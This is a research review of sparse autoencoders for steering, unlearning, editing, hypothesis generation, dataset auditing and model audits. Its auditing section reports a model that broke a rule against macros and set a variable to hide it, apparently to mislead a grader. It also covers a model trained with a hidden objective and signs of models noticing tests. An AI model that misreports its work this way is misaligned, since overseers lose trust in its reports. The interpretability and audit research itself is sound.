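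In one example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a Gemma 2 model with a layer 22 latent for hair as it continued the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it did when they steered weakly with an unrelated latent. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated the word "hair" until the end.

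### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several other ways of finding a steering direction. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers from each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, the test works as follows:

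1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that contain the concept. The model under study supplies 72 ordinary responses without it.
2. The supervised methods learn from these 144 examples. The SAE uses the latent that has the concept as its label.
3. The model answers ten everyday instructions while the researchers steer it at 14 different strengths.
4. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.
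5. The researchers choose the best strength on five instructions and report the score on the other five.

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring. When they steered with a latent for alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they steered with a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0, although the ordinary average of these ratings is 1.

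Some answers can therefore be good even when the average is low. For example, the SAEs' average of 0.165 would result if 11% of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

These are the averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Rank-1 finetuning (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
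| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. LoRA finetunes the model by training a small set of added weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction that is trained both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the example responses more likely.

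Prompting won easily, and its lead grew with model size. Its average rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE average stayed at about 0.165. In concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, prompting beat the SAE 94.5% of the time, while difference in means beat it only 58.7% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well. In the later layers, the concept became more prominent as strength increased, but in the earlier layers it peaked and then faded. ReFT-r1 always gave the highest concept rating for a given level of instruction-following, so a better direction can improve the trade-off without removing it.

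### What the labels explain

On detection, the SAE's AUROC was 0.247 lower than that of difference in means. When Wu and colleagues ignored the latents' labels and chose the latent that best separated the 144 training examples, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This reduced the gap by about 90%, to 0.025, without any change to the SAE. In many cases, the dictionary had a latent that detected the concept well, but it wasn't the one labeled with that concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor performance is partly due to the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

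The figure of 0.917 needs some caution, because a classifier that only counts words did about as well. GPT-4o-mini generated the training examples with the concept and Gemma generated those without it, so a method could partly succeed by distinguishing the two models' styles. The evaluation data make this harder by including texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense, but a latent chosen on the training data may still respond partly to style.

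Better selection did not improve steering, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157. This would be expected if the chosen latents respond partly to the writer's style. But the problem is more general, since the linear probe was among the best detectors in the comparison and still steered worse than the SAE. A probe can use any clue that separates the examples, including directions that only cancel out irrelevant signals, and adding those directions to an activation doesn't necessarily produce the concept.

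### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. They distinguish input latents, which respond to particular words in the text, from output latents, which make particular words more likely. To find the words associated with a latent, they use the logit lens, which takes the model's final step for turning activations into token scores and applies it directly to the latent's decoder direction. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

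The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that fall on one of these tokens. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. They then take the one of the 20 tokens that the model now ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

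The latent for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A latent in layer 8 that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the second latent, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent had changed the model's representation of its input, and the later layers then predicted a likely next word.

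In random samples of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores were common in the last third. Latents with both were rare, and some of them had side effects. One latent in layer 18, whose top token was "contact", made the model write about lenses.

Arad and colleagues first measured success by counting how often the 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. Removing latents with low output scores raised this count from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly built in, since the output score already measures whether steering promotes those tokens. Their rerun of AxBench on the 9B model is a better test, because a judge rates the answers against the concept:

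| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, however, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the difference was already present in the rerun before they removed any latents. They suggest that it came from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. If so, scores from their rerun can't be compared directly with those AxBench reported for the other methods.

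The filter also removes concepts whose latents all fail it, so the filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for prompting and finetuning cover all 500. The filtered result shows that some latents steer well and that a user can recognise them with little effort, but a user whose concept has no such latent still needs another method.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that steering with the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour often steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. The paper suggests adding these latents to the selection, since feature splitting may have divided the behaviour among them.

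Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from the decoder alone how much steering strength a latent needs. They used how crowded the latent's neighbourhood is and how similar its nearest neighbours are. The rank correlation between these measures and the required strength was at most 0.546 in absolute value. For BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3 8B, the measures helped predict whether a latent could steer the model, but not which of the responsive latents needed more strength. The predictions were weaker in deep layers. A user could therefore rule out some latents in advance but would still have to test the others.

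### How far the 2026 reply to AxBench goes

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026 with better labels, made by matching latents to the tags on forum posts. They clamped each latent on every token, tried 20 strengths from 100 to 575, and generated 20 answers at each strength. They chose a strength for each tag-latent pair and used cross-validation to score it on answers they hadn't used to choose it.

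On several forums, the average score came close to the one AxBench had reported for LoRA. Prompting still scored higher overall, but latents did almost as well on the concept rating alone, so these latents usually did introduce the concept in their label. The results also held at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop the method.

Tuning the strength probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with the latents' Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely in line with AxBench's. The choice of latents and labels seems to matter more. Even when Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the Neuronpedia labels, their selected latents steered better than random ones. Arad and colleagues'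 output score, one of the filters they used, added only a little.

The selection also limits the result to concepts that the dictionary matched well, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of tag and latent. AxBench started with a list of concepts and included the failures. Both results can be true of the same dictionary. Suppose 50 of 500 concepts have latents that score 0.6 and the other 450 have latents that score 0.1. The average over the best 50 is 0.6, while the average over all concepts is (50 × 0.6 + 450 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.15.

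Another weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from forum tags such as "baseball". Prompting also did better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because simple labels are easier for the model to understand. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run it on the tags. A fair test would fix a list of concepts first, run every method on all of them, and give the SAE a score of 0 wherever it has no suitable latent.

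Some errors may come from the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found steered answers that clearly contained the concept but received a concept rating of 0. In one example, steering with a latent for Spain produced code with a Spanish comment. In three of the four cases they print, however, another rating was also 0, so a correct concept rating would not have changed the overall score.

They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public collection of SAEs for that model. They regard steering as "*controlled* damage", which makes it less suitable for products than for research. Researchers can use successful steering to confirm that a label describes what a latent does and doesn't just reflect the texts used to label it.

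### Why a detector need not produce its concept

Removing a latent always changes the activation along the same direction, but later layers combine this change with the rest of the text, so its effect on the output can differ from one prompt to the next. Hoang and colleagues measured how much it differs in Gemma 2 2B. For each context in which a latent fires, they ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction, removed the latent from the reconstruction and ran the model again. The difference between the two sets of token scores is the latent's effect in that context. They then calculated

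agreement = the average cosine similarity between the effects in different contexts

If removing a latent always lowers the score of "France" and changes nothing else, the agreement is 1. If it affects a different token each time, the agreement is close to 0. Only latents with high agreement can steer the model in one consistent direction.

Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on a latent's role. A value-like latent represents fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For example, a prompt may contain a series of random words followed by "enlarged", then repeat the series, and the model has to output "enlarged" again. A latent that helps with this copying is useful whichever word comes next, so it has no particular word to promote.

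Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like latents in four tasks and three SAE designs, keeping latents that fired on at least 90% of the examples. This gave 239 cases, in which the same latent could appear for more than one task. Only three cases showed a single consistent effect. However, removing nine of the selected latents together from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

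For facts about cities, the latents' effects were more structured but rarely lay along a single direction. Of 10,632 value-like latents with enough data to judge, 25 (about 0.2%) had one consistent effect. In the three designs, 14% to 36% of these latents had effects that fell within a few dimensions. Turning up such a latent could change several related words along with the intended fact.

This may explain the gap between detection and steering in AxBench. A latent can fire on the right texts because the model uses the concept in a later computation that doesn't necessarily produce words about it. This also means that an output score measured on one neutral prompt may not hold on others.

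The percentages apply only to latents selected for these tasks, in one layer of one small model. Hoang and colleagues also removed latents at their ordinary values, whereas steering usually sets them far higher. Those higher values could have a more uniform effect. Their strict criteria also left many latents unclassified. The results are good evidence that consistent directions are uncommon in this setting, but they don't show what share of all latents can steer the model.

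### Removing knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models while preserving everything else. To rule out lucky guesses, they tested only multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

To remove knowledge from a model, researchers looked for latents that fired often on text about the unwanted subject and rarely on ordinary text. They clamped each of these latents to a negative value only on tokens where it fired.

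In the detailed example from Farrell and colleagues, clamping the latent at zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. Other latents may carry the same information because of absorption or splitting, or the information may remain in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The answer changed only when they set the latent well below zero, and the model then became just as certain of one particular wrong answer. We would expect a model that had simply lost the knowledge to guess.

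Farrell and colleagues tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They kept the latents as detectors, but whenever one fired, they pushed the activation along the direction of a randomly chosen latent. This worked much worse in Gemma 2 2B, so the original directions contributed to the result there. It worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B. In that model, the SAE may only have detected the subject, and any large disturbance may then have been enough to spoil the answer.

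By intervening on several latents at once, Farrell and colleagues could suppress answers on a larger part of the unwanted subject, but with side effects similar to or greater than those of a finetuning method called RMU. RMU trains the model to have distorted activations on the unwanted subject and unchanged ones on other text. For the same amount of unlearning, the SAE method damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as geography more than RMU did, though it disturbed the prediction of ordinary text less. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve considerably.

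The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge is still there if someone turns the intervention off. It could be useful where people can reach a model only through a company's servers, but it doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

Researchers have continued to work on the method since these 2024 results. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends clamping latents only when a condition is met. Two papers from September 2026 also use SAEs for unlearning. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* intervenes while the model is in use, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* uses contrastive SAEs to make the removal more selective. The tests by Farrell and colleagues remain relevant to all these methods, because a drop in correct answers can come from forgetting, confusion or a confident switch to something false.

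### Separating two facts about a city

An edit can also replace information instead of suppressing it. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether latents separate a city's country from its continent. They used the RAVEL test, in which a good edit would make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that it is in Europe. They trained a mask on 40 cities that the model knew, to choose which latent values to copy from one city to another.

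GPT-2 represents country and continent in separable directions, even though a country determines its continent, which could make storing the two facts separately unnecessary. Chaudhary and Geiger tested this with distributed alignment search, a supervised method that rotates the activation space until some of its dimensions carry one fact and not the other. It succeeded about 95% of the time in the early layers.

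Single neurons reached about 70%. The best of the four public SAEs, a TopK design, did about the same, and the other three did worse. In the layers with detailed results, when the aim was to change the country, the TopK SAE was two points ahead of neurons at layer 1 and three points behind at layer 5. In both cases, changing the country usually worked but often changed the continent too.

Part of the problem was reconstruction error. At layer 1, replacing the activations with an SAE's unedited reconstruction removed about 5% of GPT-2's knowledge of the cities for the TopK SAE, about half for two others, and almost all of it for the fourth. If the reconstruction loses a fact, the SAE can't be used to edit that fact, even if its latents are clean.

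GPT-2 small is an old model with little knowledge, and later SAEs did better on RAVEL, at least on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. But a user who wants to change a city's country still can't just edit a single "country" latent. When Hoang and colleagues ran the test on SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the procedure selected 2,828 latents for a city's country in the TopK SAE, 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in the ReLU SAE. Many of them rarely fired, so a smaller number probably produced most of the effect.

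### Suppressing regular expressions

Karvonen, Pai and colleagues reported a more successful application in December 2024. A company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by feeding it many generated inputs, but the model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. The researchers used latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away.

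In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks wrote that, if the result held up, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild". It is more convincing than a demonstration because the company had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers, and neither worked well enough. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues also compared their latents with directions from supervised probes, and the latents did better at both detection and steering.

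According to its *sieve coding* page, Tilde Research trained SAEs specifically for this task on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using one billion tokens of Python code and instructions about code. Training took about nine hours on an A100 GPU, so a custom dictionary for a narrow purpose doesn't have to be expensive.

This result doesn't contradict AxBench, which only tests adding a concept to an answer, not leaving one out. Prompting is very good at the first task but had failed at the second. Regular expressions are also a favourable case because they have a recognisable form and begin at a definite point in the text, so the intervention can stay off the rest of the time. Steering on every token would damage the surrounding code more.

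This is still a single case, and the company had not put the method into production. One proposal in a discussion of the study was to use ordinary software to check the model's recent output for regular expressions. If one appears, the program would go back about a hundred tokens, insert a comment that forbids regular expressions and let the model continue. That would need neither an SAE nor a probe, and steering with a latent has to work better than this baseline when the concept is so easy to recognise.

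## Finding concepts that nobody specified in advance

Tests of detection, steering and unlearning start from a named concept, such as harmful intent or hazardous biology, and SAEs mostly did worse on these tests than simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question. The concept itself may be familiar. An editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that headlines about surprise get more clicks.

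### The argument for discovery

Peng and colleagues reason as follows:

1. In the tasks where SAEs lost, the user supplies the concept and wants a detector for it or a change in the model's output.
2. Someone who can name the concept has more direct methods. A linear probe reads the whole activation, while the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information. Prompting steers well because developers train chat models to follow instructions.
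3. These methods don't suggest concepts. A probe for surprise needs texts labelled for surprise, so somebody must already have thought of it.
4. A dictionary is a list of candidates, short enough to search and varied enough to contain useful answers. The researcher can pick out the latents with some property of interest, such as predicting clicks.
5. Once a latent has a description, the researcher can label texts for the described concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that misses cases can therefore still lead to a correct finding, whereas the same misses would directly harm a detector.

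A latent can miss many instances of a concept and still be useful for discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of headlines mention surprise, and that these do well 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, a difference of 10 percentage points. If a latent fires on a random half of the surprise headlines and on nothing else, the measured difference is still about 9.5 points, because the missed cases make up only about 5% of the headlines on which it doesn't fire. If it fires on all the surprise headlines and on equally many unrelated ones, the difference falls to 5 points. False firings therefore do more harm here than misses. Misses still make an effect harder to distinguish from chance, and if they follow a pattern, the researcher may end up with too narrow a concept.

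A probe may also suggest a concept that nobody had labelled. A researcher can train it on the outcome itself, such as clicks, and read the texts on which it scores highest. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that one probe finds only the single most relevant, coarse pattern, while a set of latents can separate several independent ones. A dictionary therefore has the largest advantage over a probe when an outcome has many causes.

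Peng and colleagues rely on two main examples. One is hypothesis generation, from an earlier paper by the same five authors. The other is Anthropic's 2025 study of how a Claude model writes a rhyming couplet. That study used slightly different methods from ordinary SAEs. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model planned its rhyme. Interventions supported this reading. The latent's precision mattered because a latent for animals in general would not have settled the question.

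SAEs have also succeeded with a known concept, in suppressing regular expressions. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may improve on tasks that involve such concepts. They also acknowledge that someone who considers steering and monitoring the most important problems could agree with the whole argument and still see little reason to invest in SAEs.

### From texts to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as the number of stars in a restaurant review. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict the outcome:

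1. Turn each text into an embedding, a single vector of 1,536 numbers, and train a TopK SAE on these vectors. About a thousand latents are enough, because the dictionary only has to cover one kind of text.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty on the weights. Adjust the penalty until exactly the desired number of latents, say 20, keep a weight other than zero.
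3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a latent fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and ask for a concept that only the former contain. Repeat this to get three descriptions, and keep the one that best separates 100 other strong cases from 100 weak ones.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which texts in a held-out set contain each concept, and test whether these marks predict the outcome. With 20 concepts, each needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

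The SAE is used here to study the texts, not the language model that produced the embeddings, so the result doesn't depend on whether the latents are that model's true features.

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much a poor description can cost. Let Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score of a latent is

S(latent) = |average Y where it fires − average Y where it does not|

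and S(concept) compares texts with and without the described concept in the same way. They prove that

|S(concept) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

where m is the smaller of the latent's precision and recall for the concept, and q is the smaller of two shares: texts without the concept and texts on which the latent doesn't fire. Suppose a latent separates the texts by 0.30, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.8 and q is 0.94. The concept then separates them by at least 0.30 − 0.20/0.94 ≈ 0.09.

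For the latent that misses half of the surprise headlines, the worst-case gap under the formula is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, while the real gap is about 0.005. In the paper's headline data, the confirmed concepts had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26. For latents of similar strength, the formula would guarantee an effect only if precision and recall were both above about 0.75 for the strongest and 0.91 for the weakest, so in practice the evidence has to come from the held-out test.

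Movva and colleagues ran that test on pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, on restaurant reviews from Yelp, and on speeches in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007. They compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples. Each method proposed 20 concepts per dataset. The table shows how many passed the test and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome, measured by AUROC for headlines and speeches and by the share of variance explained (R²) for reviews:

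| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

In total, 45 of the 60 concepts from the SAE passed, compared with 24 for the next best method. HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better, but some of its hypotheses merely restated the question, for example that disappointed customers give low ratings. The SAE found more specific concepts, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

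Some findings also went beyond earlier research on the same data. For the speeches, a list of 300 partisan phrases from a well-known study predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 SAE concepts raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the concepts still predicted party after accounting for the phrases. One phrase on the list was "oil companies", which doesn't show whether the speaker supported or opposed them, whereas the corresponding SAE concept was criticism of oil companies.

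The method was also cheaper and faster than NLParam. Analysing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while NLParam cost about $70 and took 15 hours on a smaller sample. An SAE computes all its latents for a text at once, so the method needs a language model only to describe and check the few latents it selects. BERTopic cost even less, at $0.19.

To check their method against known answers, Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tried to recover the topics. The SAE found a related concept for each topic, but only two matched exactly. The concept it found was too narrow for roads in the northeastern United States (New York state highways) and too broad for battles since 1800 (historical battles in general). The average F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic.

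A confirmed concept may also have a mundane explanation. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so this probably reflects who managed the proceedings rather than what the parties believed. Another confirmed concept, economic growth, had a separation score of just 0.01. The headline data are better suited to causal claims because Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers. But a headline that mentions surprise usually differs from the alternatives in other ways too.

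Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) takes other variables into account when selecting latents, which could help with procedural phrases of this kind. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on an outside collection of texts, so the candidate concepts don't depend on the data under study. It also uses formal tests of many concepts at once.

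Researchers have used the same approach to study language models through their output. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different chatbots. GPT-OSS-120B used tables more often than a Qwen model, and its responses also contained corrupted characters, which few people would have thought to look for. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds typical cues of AI-written text and builds classifiers from them. Peng and colleagues also describe a study of the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots. In it, raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

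### Finding faults in datasets

When Smith and colleagues prepared their test for harmful intent, they looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection, Alpaca, contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before running the experiment.

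The SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed. Smith and colleagues note that a researcher could inspect and clean a dataset using a small model that has public SAEs, then use the cleaned data to probe a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, an established collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. The sentences it fired on were often ungrammatical even when they were marked as grammatical. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. That figure may be too high, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in the dataset's original validation.

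They used the majority vote as the correct answer and compared the latent with a 128-latent probe and with logistic regression on the activations. All three were about equally accurate overall. The single latent did best on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, and logistic regression did considerably worse. This is plausible, because the SAE had learned the latent without the faulty labels. But if the overall accuracy was the same, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences, so it was useful for finding suspicious labels but was not a better judge of grammar.

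In another dataset, the task was to tell AI-written text from human text. A latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes read only the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same faults with a linear probe. In CoLA, the sentences that logistic regression classified differently from their labels were also mostly ungrammatical. For the AI-written text, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE is therefore not necessary for finding such faults. However, the researchers had already found both problems using latents, so they knew what to look for. Someone without that knowledge might not notice the problems as quickly. Smith and colleagues suspected that, with more time,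 they could have found the problems in their own study without SAEs, but they doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes unless they had also read through the data.

### Auditing a model

In an audit, investigators look for unwanted behaviour and its causes without knowing what they will find, so they can't train a probe for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created a test case for audits by training a language model to have a hidden objective. Smith and colleagues counted the potential use of SAEs in audits among the few encouraging signs for the method.

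*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

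The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to a given output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the latent for 92 that fired on the tool's result. Here the latents helped confirm a hypothesis that came from another method.

### Descriptions in place of a dictionary

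That other method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the list of directions with text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the error small:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from the description‖²

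Like an SAE, an NLA learns without concept labels, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of entries, and nobody has to label entries afterwards. The two copies produced nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started by training them on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

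The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so any such code carried little of the information.

In the most convincing case of discovery, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five conversations that the researchers analysed, the NLA's descriptions named the later language long before the model began writing in it. They also suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data,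 which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

NLAs have their own reliability problems, mainly invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, and more training didn't reduce that rate. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

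An audit needs claims about what the model is thinking, but researchers can't check these against the text as they can claims about the input. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model was told not to use macros in a script but used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that it meant to mislead a grader, although it wrote nothing about this.

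To check such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions change when they should. They looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed someone was testing it, and counted a conversation if they found a sign at any of 50 sampled tokens. These signs appeared more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations had any signs, and both were about designing evaluations. These results support the method for one kind of belief, but they don't establish that a given description of a model's motive is correct.

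Agents with an NLA also found the cause of the misalignment in the model from Marks and colleagues more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without access to the data that had caused it. NLAs therefore look like serious competition for SAEs in audits. SAE latents are still easier to check, because a latent is the same unit on every text, while an NLA writes a new description each time. A researcher can count how often a latent fires over a whole collection of texts and measure its precision and recall.

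### How unclean latents distort discovery

Testing a proposed concept on new data can expose a false discovery, but it can't reveal concepts missing from the dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, since SAEs mainly recover frequent features.

Splitting can hide even a common concept. Suppose 10% of reviews mention poor hygiene, and the effect on the rating is five times its standard error, well above the threshold of about three for 20 concepts. If the SAE divides these reviews equally among 25 narrow latents for hair in the soup, dirty tables and so on, each latent fires on only 0.4% of reviews. Each latent's effect is then about as large as its standard error, so none of the 25 would stand out. Absorption is less harmful here as long as the general latent still fires on many of the concept's cases.

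A wrong label can lead a researcher to pursue a concept that isn't there, which the held-out test should catch. It can also lead a researcher to discard a real finding. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. If this latent had predicted an outcome, a test of the label would probably have failed, and the researcher might have given up on a real pattern. If a latent predicts well on new data and its label doesn't, the label needs rechecking.

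### What the absence of a latent can show

An auditor who finds no latent for deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. How much the missing latent says depends on how likely the dictionary was to contain one. Suppose the auditor initially considers it 50% likely that the model represents a certain concept. If the SAE has a recognisable latent for 40% of such concepts, finding none lowers the probability to

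0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If the SAE covered 95% of such concepts, the probability would fall to about 5%. The auditor can estimate the true coverage by choosing concepts of similar kind and frequency that the model clearly handles, then counting how many have a latent. Searching SAEs with other random seeds and widths also helps, although they may all miss the same rare concepts.

If a latent for a concept doesn't fire, that doesn't prove the concept is absent, because absorption, a change of language or reconstruction error can keep the latent from firing. If the auditor suspects a specific concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe.

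### Confirming a discovered concept

1. Set aside test data before selecting any latents, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Some Upworthy headlines, for example, appeared in several experiments.
2. Select latents on the training data and record how many candidates were in the running.
3. Write several descriptions of each selected latent, and choose between them on texts that played no part in writing them.
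4. Label the test data for the described concept without looking at the latent's values. If a language model does the labelling, have people check a sample.
5. Test whether the concept predicts the outcome, correct for the number of concepts tested, and report the size of the effect as well as its significance.
6. Repeat the test while accounting for simple alternatives such as length, formatting, source and concepts that are already known.
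7. Train a linear probe on the outcome and read its highest-scoring texts. If they show the same pattern, the finding doesn't depend on the SAE.
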